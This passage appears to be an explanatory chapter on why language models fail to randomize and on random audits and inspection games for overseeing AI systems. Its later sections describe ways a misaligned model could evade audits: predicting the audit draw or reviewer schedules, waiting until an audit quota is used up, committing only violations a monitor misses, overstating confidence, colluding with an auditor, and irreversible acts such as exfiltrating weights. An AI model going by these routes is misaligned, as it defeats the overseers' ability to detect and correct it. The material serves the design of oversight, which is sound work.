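To randomize well, an agent has to notice that a fixed choice could be exploited, find the right probabilities, and then draw an action with those probabilities. The guard in the two-asset game could fail at the first step by always standing at the valuable asset, at the second by choosing 50/50 odds instead of 80/20, or at the third by choosing 80/20 and then following a fixed schedule. Without help, language models usually fail at the third step, even when they have just written down the correct probabilities. Supplying a random number from outside the model fixes that step, but models still make mistakes in the first two often enough for an opponent to profit.

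### Why sampling noise is not a chosen mixture

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a score, and a separate program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the *temperature*. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the program always takes the top-scoring token.

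At temperature T, two answers whose scores differ by g have odds of e^(g/T) to 1. A 70/30 split at T = 1 therefore needs a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between answers with specified probabilities and found gaps of more than 14 on some requests. With a gap of 14 at T = 1, the less likely answer would come up about once in 1.2 million draws. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but users can set it no higher than 2.

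A higher temperature also pushes a model's choices toward an even split, whatever the target probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 in a game where it should have chosen one action 12.5% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its actual rate from 28.1% to 31.7%.

Another problem is that the program draws tokens, not actions. As *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probabilities of the first token don't determine the choice between them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and by then the reasoning may have made one option nearly certain. Chance can still lead the reasoning to different conclusions in different runs, but nothing makes their frequencies match the intended probabilities.

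### Drawing from stated probabilities

The simplest test gives a model the probabilities and asks it only to pick an answer according to them. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each value of p. At p = 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time. Once p passed 50%, its answers switched from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1", and setting the temperature to 2 made almost no difference. Seven other models showed the same switch. At exactly 50%, Gemini gave some answers more often than their alternatives, such as "sun" over "moon", but it stopped giving them when the request lowered their probability to 49%.

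Foster ran a similar test on six newer models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Foster used the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their developers' paid services. Each request named two letters and told the model to choose one of them with a specified probability between 1% and 99%. Foster varied the letters and their order, and started a new conversation for every decision.

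When the models reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so every time the probabilities were unequal, and Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies. Across the nine target probabilities, the average error was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A model that always picked the more likely letter, and chose each letter half the time when the target was 50%, would have had an average error of 15.4 points.

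Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 points to 18.4. The error was lower when Qwen had to answer at once because it then sometimes chose the less likely letter. A keyword search found that Nemotron imagined the outcome of a random draw in 82% of its reasoning texts and Gemma did so in 65%, but the imagined outcome almost always favored the more likely letter.

Gu and colleagues show how much a failure to randomize can help an attacker. They told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. An attacker who knows how often a model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. Equal probabilities would let 75% of these attacks succeed, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. Over 1,024 requests to each model, the actual choices would have let 96.6% succeed against one model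 and 99.9% against each of the other two. Inspecting the same server every time would have let 100% succeed, so the models' attempts to randomize helped very little.

Broader tests give similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, using 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 sampling problems and checks whether 100 answers to each could plausibly have come from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems, and reasoning helped only somewhat. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 passed about 15%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B passed about 18%.

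*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can limit an action to a low rate, so these failures do not let an overseer rule out rare, random misbehavior.

### Patterns in place of chance

A model that can see its earlier choices can correct its overall frequencies, but it tends to do so predictably. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous choices. When the target was 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with half for a fair coin, so an opponent who bet on a switch would usually have been right.

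The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12. When the target was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. An opponent could exploit this regularity, as an attacker could exploit the guard's rota.

Yang and Zhang saw the same thing when they asked for two answers in one reply. When the target was just below 50%, the first answer was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". With ten answers per reply, the average came close to the target, but the number of "1"s varied much less between replies than it should have.

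In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had older models play 50 rounds of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters came close to the equilibrium frequencies of 50/50, but by alternating between the two choices, which measuring frequencies alone would not have revealed. In some runs at temperature zero, one player won every round even though the overall frequencies were exactly 50/50. The models also played 12 randomly generated games that had only a mixed equilibrium, and none came near it.

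### Why the models know more than they can do

GPT-4o can describe a distribution that it cannot draw from. When Jang and colleagues asked it 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured the mismatch as the share of probability on the wrong options. This share averaged 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 for descriptions across five tasks.

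Much of the problem seems to come from *post-training*, in which developers take a base model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give good answers. Jang and colleagues found that the mismatch in OLMo-2 rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of post-training. To check whether any extra training would increase the mismatch, they compared three versions of Qwen2.5. The mismatch was 0.20 in the base model, 0.17 in a version with much more training on code, and 0.54 in the version trained to follow instructions. But all three base models they tested also failed when there were five options with unequal probabilities.

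A likely reason is that post-training usually scores one answer at a time. As in the stop sign example, varying the answer then can't score higher on average than always giving the best one, so training favors repeating that answer. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together, which could reward a model for giving each answer with the right frequency, but they did not test this.

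### Choosing the probabilities in a game

A model that plays a game has to find the probabilities before it can draw from them. Foster tested this with a form of matching pennies in which one prize is larger than the others. In one version, the payoffs to Row and Column, in that order, were:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

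In equilibrium, Row's probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs, so Row would still play Top half the time if the $80 prize were larger. Column plays Left only one time in eight, to offset the attraction of that prize. If the prize were $40, Column would play Left one time in four.

With reasoning but no randomizing tool, all six models favored Top, the move that could win the large prize. When that prize was eight times the base amount, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People do much the same. In an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of subjects in Row's position chose Top. In Column's position, when the equilibrium rate for Left was 12.5%, Gemini never played Left and Nemotron played it 47% of the time. Haiku came closest overall, playing Left 16.7% of the time in that case and 19.4% when the equilibrium rate was 25%.

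Even a rate close to equilibrium can come from fixed choices. When Row's prize for matching was the same on Top as on Bottom, the equilibrium was an even split for both players, and Gemma's overall rate for Top was exactly 50%. But as Row, it chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. The split was even because Foster switched the order of the actions, and an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

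Foster read 68 of the models' replies to see where they went wrong. All 12 from Qwen, all 16 from Gemma and all 20 from Haiku included a calculation of equilibrium probabilities, followed by an argument for a single action. Some replies gave Right as the answer because it had the higher equilibrium probability, which doesn't justify choosing it every time. One Gemma reply described its equilibrium strategy as a coin toss, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and gave Top as the answer.

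In a single game, this may be less irrational than it looks. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium policy, both actions have the same average payoff, so a model loses nothing on average by picking one. Foster's prompt described a one-time game and didn't ask the models to randomize or even to maximize their earnings. It becomes a problem when many copies of a model face the same decision and all make the same choice, because an opponent can then learn the model's habits from one copy and use them against the others.

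### What an external random number fixes

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to ask for a number and what to do with it. In the table, the error is the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities. The gain is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could win in the game, as a percentage of that payoff. Foster estimated the gain by using half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how well that action did.

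| Model | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

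The tool removed almost all of the error in the models' draws. Even perfect randomizing would have produced an average error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, for which Foster collected more replies. But in the game, an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

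Gemma mostly failed to use the tool when it mattered. It used the tool to get a number in 98% of decisions when no prize was larger than the rest, but in only 7% when Row had a larger prize. Nemotron used the tool in 94% of decisions with a larger prize, but its probabilities were often wrong. As Column, it should have played Left 12.5% of the time but did so about 31% of the time. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and came close to the right probabilities.

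### Noticing that randomizing would help

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) isolated the decision to randomize by giving the model a ready-made random choice. In the game, two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. Each player races one unused horse per round, and the faster horse wins. Choosing uniformly at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium policy, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before each move, the program suggested a random horse, which the model could use or ignore.

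The two weaker models ignored the suggestions even when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. Stronger models followed the suggestions more when given this hint, especially against each other. Against weak opponents, they went back to choosing for themselves and exploited the opponents' habits, which is sensible when an opponent is predictable. The evidence is limited because Yang tested models from early 2025 and ran only ten tournaments for each pair.

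Whether a model considers randomizing also depends on how the prompt describes the problem. When Yang and Zhang presented a game as matching pennies, models worked out the right mixture but did not carry it out. When they presented nearly the same game as a startup choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, models were much less likely to consider a mixture and instead tried to guess what the rival would expect. An AI system that handles business or security decisions will more often be given problems described in the second way.

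### Producing randomness inside the model

A model can randomize better without a tool if it first writes a random string and then uses it to calculate a choice, as Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to do in *String Seed of Thought*. A common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. This works because small biases in the characters tend to cancel. If each of ten independent digits is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, their sum is even with probability (1 + 0.4¹⁰)/2, or about 50.005%.

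With this method, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the accuracy of an ordinary random number generator. Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. The model's average score stayed near zero, as expected for an unexploitable player, but it lost when simply told to choose at random. The method is less reliable for models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong. It can also fail if the model uses only the first character of the string, which may be the same almost every time.

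A model that can run code may still fail to randomize. Gu and colleagues found that their Gemini models wrote correct code to draw a random number, but the environment that ran it appeared to start from the same seed each time, so the results repeated. The two copies in the earlier box game had the same problem. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time helped, but not every model did so consistently, and requests made at almost the same moment could still give biased results. Models asked to invent a seed kept choosing the same few.

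Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters did well at turning a fresh random number in the prompt into a draw from an even or bell-shaped distribution, because this takes only a fixed calculation. Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls.

### Leaving the draw to the surrounding system

Developers should therefore have the system around the model make the random draw. When they know the right probabilities, they should specify those too. If a model has to inspect each of four servers a quarter of the time, a short program can pick a server at random and pass the choice to the model. Foster recommends both prescribing the distribution and providing the randomizer in such cases, because a model that only has access to a randomizer may not use it.

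The program should also fix in advance which numbers lead to which action. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, the models nearly always followed a valid rule. But at 50%, Gemma sometimes chose the named letter when the number was below one half and sometimes when it was above. Either rule is fair if the model chooses it before the draw. A model that picks the rule after seeing the number can select either action, so the draw would not constrain a misaligned model's choice.

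When nobody knows the right mixture beforehand, the model can write down the probabilities and let a program make the draw. Models are much better at describing a distribution than at drawing from one, but they can still get the mixture wrong. Of the 20 Haiku replies that Foster read, 17 gave the correct equilibrium probabilities, two gave wrong ones and one left the calculation unfinished.

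## Random audits and the inspection game

An overseer with a good source of random numbers still has to decide how often to check. Checking everything may take too many resources, but misbehavior becomes worthwhile if checks are too rare. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for crime, taxes and arms control.

The usual starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to get more from it than from using their time in another way. Suppose an offense brings in Y, conviction has probability p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f. The offender's expected utility is then

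pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U gives the utility of each amount. The driver at the stop sign did much the same calculation when he weighed a 10% chance of a ticket against the cost of stopping.

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average punishment, p times f. A 1% chance of a fine of 200 deters them as well as a 10% chance of a fine of 20, and it takes far fewer patrols. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to convict very rarely and punish very heavily. This works even better against people who dislike risk, but less well against people who like it, because a rare heavy fine deters them less than a frequent light one with the same average. Becker thought many real offenders like risk, since people with experience of the courts say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. He also noted that juries may refuse to convict when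 the punishment is very harsh.

### The inspection game

Becker treated the probability of conviction as something that society sets. An *inspection game* includes the inspector's reaction to how people behave, since an inspector who finds that everyone obeys the rules has little reason to keep inspecting. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field back to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the other uses.

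*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a pair of AI models. A *solver* answers a request and either behaves well or misbehaves, for example by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. An *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. The *audit rate* is the probability that a given answer gets this check.

Suppose the solver gains 2 from misbehaving, and its reward for a good verdict is 10 higher than its (negative) reward for a bad one. The auditor gains 5 for catching misbehavior, loses 1 for every check, and loses another 1 if the checked answer was fine (a false alarm). The table lists the solver's payoff first and the auditor's second, relative to good behavior with no check.

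| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves well | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | −8, 4 | 2, 0 |

If the solver always behaves well, the auditor does best by never checking. The solver then gains by misbehaving, so the auditor has a reason to check, and the solver has a reason to behave well again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices because one side always wants to switch.

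In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other with no better move, as in the two-asset game. With an audit rate of a, misbehaving is worth 2 − 10a to the solver, which is zero at a = 0.2. If the solver behaves well with probability q, a check is worth 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q to the auditor, which is zero at q = 2/3. In general, Agarwal and colleagues find that

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward − penalty) = 2/10 = 0.2

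alignment rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost) = (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 2/3.

The solver therefore misbehaves in a third of its answers, and the auditor checks only a fifth of those, so about 27% of all answers contain misbehavior that nobody catches.

These figures assume that a check always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that it flags 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The audit rate then has to be 0.2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 29%, to have the same effect on the solver. If the solver also makes mistakes, so that 5% of the answers it intends to be good turn out bad and 5% of those it intends to be bad turn out good, the rate rises to about 32%. A check that hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones may not deter the solver even if the auditor checks every answer.

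### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the gap between reward and penalty from 10 to 20 lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 0.2 to 0.1, but the alignment rate stays at 2/3 because its formula doesn't include the penalty. The share of answers with uncaught misbehavior rises from 27% to 30%. Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and it became known as the paradox of penalties. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the gain from crime has no effect on the equilibrium crime rate either. If misbehaving were worth 4 to the solver instead of 2, the auditor would check twice as often and the solver would misbehave as often as before.

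A heavier penalty improves the solver's behavior at first, which leaves the auditor with less to catch. The auditor then checks less often, until the solver gains from misbehaving again. The alignment rate therefore depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Halving the audit cost raises it to 75%, and raising the reward for catching misbehavior from 5 to 11 raises it to 83%.

The paradox therefore depends on the auditor's payoffs staying the same when the penalty changes. If the catch reward doubled along with the gap, the alignment rate would rise to 82%. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, heavier punishment did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. A heavier penalty can therefore still help in practice, though the overseer will probably lose some of the benefit if it audits less.

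Models that learn from each other's behavior may not settle at the equilibrium. They can keep cycling, with good behavior leading to lax auditing and lax auditing leading to misbehavior.

### Committing to an audit rate

An overseer can avoid the paradox by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when checks find nothing. At a rate of 21%, misbehaving has an expected value of 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, so a solver that is told the rate does best by always behaving well.

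Commitment can greatly reduce the overseer's losses. Suppose the overseer loses 10 from uncaught misbehavior and, as before, 1 from each check and another 1 from each false alarm. Caught misbehavior adds no loss beyond the check. Without commitment, the overseer loses an average of 3 per answer in equilibrium. If it commits to checking 21% of answers, it loses an average of 0.42, even though every check is now a false alarm.

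Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful again. With a gap of 20, an audit rate just above 10% is enough, which halves the cost of auditing. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never leave an auditor who can commit worse off.

Game theorists call this arrangement *inspector leadership*, and Michael Maschler analyzed it in 1966. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose probabilities the other side can verify. The other side has no reason to prefer obeying to violating when the inspection rate is exactly at equilibrium, so the inspector may have to inspect very slightly more often.

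The promised audit rate is hard to maintain. Once the solver behaves well, every check costs money and finds nothing, and an auditor rewarded for catching misbehavior will want to stop. Someone who would be harmed by misbehavior should therefore set the rate. A simple program can then select outputs at random and send them for review, without anyone deciding whether each check seems worthwhile.

An overseer can also delegate the checks to an auditor that is rewarded separately for making them, but the auditor and the solver could then collude. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the economist David Rahman showed that occasional planted violations can keep the auditor honest. The overseer knows where the planted violations are, so it can tell whether the auditor looked.

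When an inspector can't commit to a policy in advance, regular inspections may work better than random ones. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an agent that stays compliant or noncompliant until its state changes at a random time, at a rate that depends on its effort. Among the equilibria that are best for the inspector, fixed inspection cycles achieve the most compliance. The inspector would do better still if it could commit to random inspections. Anyone can see whether an inspector kept to a schedule, whereas a low number of random checks might just be luck. Surprise also matters less for a lasting fault, such as a safety filter that someone has switched off, than for a single false answer.

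### When the inspections run out

Inspectors often have a fixed number of inspections, and the other side may be able to count how many are left. Von Stengel extends a game that Melvin Dresher devised for arms control in 1962, in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a longer period.

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over four days, and the other side wants to commit one violation. The other side's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and -1 if it is caught. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 on the second day, 1/3 on the third and 1 on the last. The inspection therefore has a 20% chance of falling on each of the first three days and a 40% chance of falling on the last.

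If the inspector commits to this plan, the other side obeys until the inspection has happened and then violates. It gets this chance whenever the inspection comes before the last day, which happens 60% of the time.

A monthly quota of audits creates the same opportunity for an AI system that can tell when its overseer has used up the quota. A separate random draw for each output avoids this because past audits don't affect the chance of the next one, but it makes the workload uneven. At an audit rate of 20%, 1,000 outputs lead to 200 audits on average, and usually to between about 175 and 225.

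### An experiment with two trained models

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver and an auditor together. Both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then either abstained or wrote one test that a correct program should pass but that this program should fail if it had a bug. A set of trusted tests showed whether the program was correct.

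Training took 80 rounds. In each round, the solver and then the auditor trained by reinforcement learning under one of eight reward profiles, which differed in settings such as the reward for abstaining and the penalty for missing a bug. A third program, the controller, measured the results on other problems and picked the profile for the next round. It counted a correct program as 1, a caught error as 0.5, an abstention as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1. The controller picked profiles by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each option based on its past results and selects the option with the highest score. This keeps it trying options with few past results.

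Agarwal and colleagues defined the hallucination rate as the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. They compared adaptive rewards with two fixed reward profiles, and with training the solver alone for the same number of steps.

| Training method | Hallucination rate at the end |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
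| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%, so only the adaptive rewards made much difference. They cut the hallucination rate by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the rate was 57% with adaptive rewards and 84% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

The run with default rewards failed in the way the inspection game would suggest. As the solver wrote more correct programs, the auditor had less to gain from testing them. Partway through training, it was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and the solver's remaining errors went unnoticed.

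Much of the improvement under adaptive rewards came from answering fewer questions. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with adaptive rewards got fewer problems right overall than the one with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse than the original model on the controller's own scale. But it chose well when to abstain. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the problems it had skipped, 99% of its programs were wrong, compared with 85% across all the problems.

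The experiment is also limited because each method had only one training run, the models were small, and coding is unusual in that tests can settle whether an answer is right. The controller used all eight profiles about equally, 8 to 11 times each, and ended with nearly the same estimate for all of them. The benefit may therefore have come from varying the rewards, or from the profiles that encouraged abstaining, more than from finding the best profile. A run with profiles picked at random would help test this.

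The experiment also does not test whether random audits at a fixed rate deter a model. The trusted tests affected the solver's reward even when the auditor missed an error, so the solver would have had an incentive to write correct programs without audits.

### Which outputs to check

Some outputs deserve more checks than others. Economists study how to decide what to check with models of *costly state verification*, which Robert Townsend introduced in 1979. In these models, a person reports something that only they know, such as their income, and the other party can pay to verify it. Later work identified conditions under which the best policy is to verify at random, with a probability that depends on the report.

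Das and colleagues give the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit open only to people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot afford to verify every claim. In one of their numerical examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment gains 1 but pays a penalty of 4 if audited, so an audit rate above 25% makes the false claim unprofitable. Claims for the smaller payment don't need to be audited, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

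In this example, an audit costs the agency 1. The agency values a payment to the right group at 3 for the first half of applicants and 4 for the second, and a payment to the wrong group at 0. If indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the agency, its average payoff per applicant is as follows.

| Audit rate for larger claims | Agency's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 26% | 1.87 |
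| 100% | 1.50 |

Almost all the benefit of auditing comes from crossing the threshold, so auditing more often than that adds work for little gain. The overseer of an AI system could similarly check reports of "all tests pass" more often than reports of "I could not finish the task", since a false claim of success usually brings more reward than a false claim of failure.

The same reasoning applies to tasks with different stakes. Suppose misbehaving is worth 6 to a model in one task out of ten and 0.5 in the rest, and the gap between reward and penalty is 10. Auditing just over 60% of the high-stakes tasks and just over 5% of the others deters misbehavior in both groups, for an overall rate of about 10.5%. A single rate for all tasks would have to be above 60%.

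Fixed rules for choosing what to check are easier to exploit than random selection. If an overseer checks only the answers for which a model reports low confidence, the model can avoid checks by reporting high confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that language models systematically overstated their confidence when doing so affected how a system allocated something among them. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a finding by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe that random checks can do better than confidence-based checks when the models' confidence is unreliable and their errors are correlated.

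An overseer can combine flagging with random review. In a protocol that Agarwal and colleagues propose but did not test, an auditor flags the answers it thinks are wrong, and a more expensive judge, such as a human, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither the answering model nor the auditor can see it. The auditor therefore cannot reliably hide errors by leaving them unflagged, and the overseer can penalize it for those that the random reviews expose.

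The judge can also use the random reviews to estimate how many errors the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds that 30 are wrong. The judge also reviews a random tenth of the other 950 and finds 2 wrong answers. Each of these 2 represents about ten wrong answers among the 950, so the estimated total is 30 + 20 = 50 wrong answers, or 5%. Counting only the answers the judge reviewed would give 32 out of 145, or 22%. The 5% estimate is rough because one more error in the random sample would add ten to the total.

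An overseer who only wants to measure a model's accuracy can get a more precise estimate from the same number of random checks by first grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of this using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. Human reviewers checked 200 answers drawn at random from the confidence groups. When the number of checks was proportional to the size of each group, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 percentage points. Checking equally many answers from each group gave an error of 4.6 points, because it used too many checks on small groups. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helps slightly when the checks are proportional to group size.

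### Many small violations or one large one

Let a be the audit rate and d the probability that an audit detects a violation when there is one. A single violation escapes with probability 1 − ad. If the audits are independent, all of k violations escape with probability (1 − ad)ᵏ, so the chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − ad)ᵏ.

With an audit rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, each violation has a 4% chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one grows quickly as the number of violations increases.

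| Number of violations | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

A model that cheats on one task in a hundred commits about 100 violations in 10,000 tasks, so auditing even a small random share of the tasks will almost certainly expose it. If many copies of the model behave alike, their violations all count toward the total. If each violation has a 4% chance of being caught, the first detection comes, on average, at the 25th violation. This delay is acceptable if each violation does little harm and the overseer can correct the model afterwards.

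The formula is too optimistic when audits share a blind spot. If the detection rate is 80% because auditors always recognize four kinds of violation and never recognize a fifth, a model that commits only the fifth kind will never be caught, however often it does so.

Random sampling is a poor defense against a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending a model's weights to an outside computer. At the rates above, sampling misses the act 96% of the time. In Becker's terms, a 4% chance of detection deters a risk-neutral agent only if the penalty is more than 25 times the gain. But a model that has escaped its overseer's control may not face any penalty, and detecting the act later doesn't undo the harm. The overseer therefore has to check every action of this kind before it takes effect.

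Checking everything also makes sense where automated monitoring is cheap enough. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its strongest models, so it doesn't need to sample them.

### What deterrence assumes about a model

During training, audits can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't know about them. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something when training makes the model more likely to do it, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. At the 21% audit rate in the earlier example, misbehaving gets less reward on average than behaving well, so training should gradually discourage it. The signal is noisy, though, because the 79% of violations that aren't audited still get more reward than good behavior would have.

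Once developers deploy a model and stop updating it, audits can deter it only if it considers them when choosing how to act. The model has to know roughly how often audits happen and work out that misbehaving isn't worth the risk. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* found that models overstated their confidence much less when they had help calculating their own payoffs. An overseer may therefore get better results by telling a model the audit rate and the consequences than by leaving it to guess.

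The model must also care about the consequences of being caught. The threat of retraining or shutdown may deter a scheming model, but it gives no reason for restraint to a model that cares only about finishing its current task or expects its developers to replace it soon anyway.

Finally, the model must be unable to predict the draw. If it can tell which outputs the overseer will check, it can behave well on those and misbehave on the rest, whatever the audit rate. It might predict the draw by reproducing the random number generator's seed, or by noticing that reviewers work only at certain hours. If the overseer draws after the output is final, as in the protocol with flags and random reviews, the model can't see the result in time to act on it. Hidden tests before deployment are harder to protect, because the model sees the test before it acts.

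## When surprise checks work better than announced ones

Once an overseer has decided how much to check, it can either announce which outputs it will check or publish only the probability of a check and keep the targets secret. Announcing the targets concentrates good behavior on them. Secrecy spreads the incentive to behave well over every output that might be checked, but the incentive for each one is then weaker and may be too weak to change behavior.

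### How much of the syllabus to announce

Teachers worry that students will learn only what is on the test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, treats this as the same problem as deterring speeding with a few patrol cars. If the police announce where the cars will be, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere as long as the average risk of a fine outweighs the gain from speeding. Otherwise, they speed everywhere.

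Suppose an exam covers 10 of a course's 100 topics, with one question on each. Students can answer only questions on topics they have learned, and a right answer is worth 10 units of effort to them. If the teacher announces the 10 topics, a student learns those 10 as long as each takes less than 10 units of effort. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 1 unit on average. A fast learner who needs 0.5 units per topic then learns all 100, while a slower one who needs 2 learns none. This is why Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning hard. In a class with both kinds of student, secrecy leads to more learning in total if more than a tenth of them are fast learners.

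The teacher could also announce a shortlist and draw the ten questions from it at random. A shorter list gives students more reason to learn each topic on it.

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if the teacher announces nothing | Topics learned if the teacher announces the ten | Topics learned with the best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

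If there are m questions worth B each and learning each topic takes effort c, students will learn a whole shortlist of up to mB/c topics. When c is 2, the limit is 100/2 = 50 topics. Students are indifferent at exactly 50, so a shortlist of 49 is safe. Announcing the exact questions is therefore rarely the best choice in this example, even for slow learners.

In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) found that the best strategy for police who want to minimize crime can include random crackdowns, which are occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. Steady surveillance may be too light to deter anyone, whereas a crackdown deters people while it lasts.

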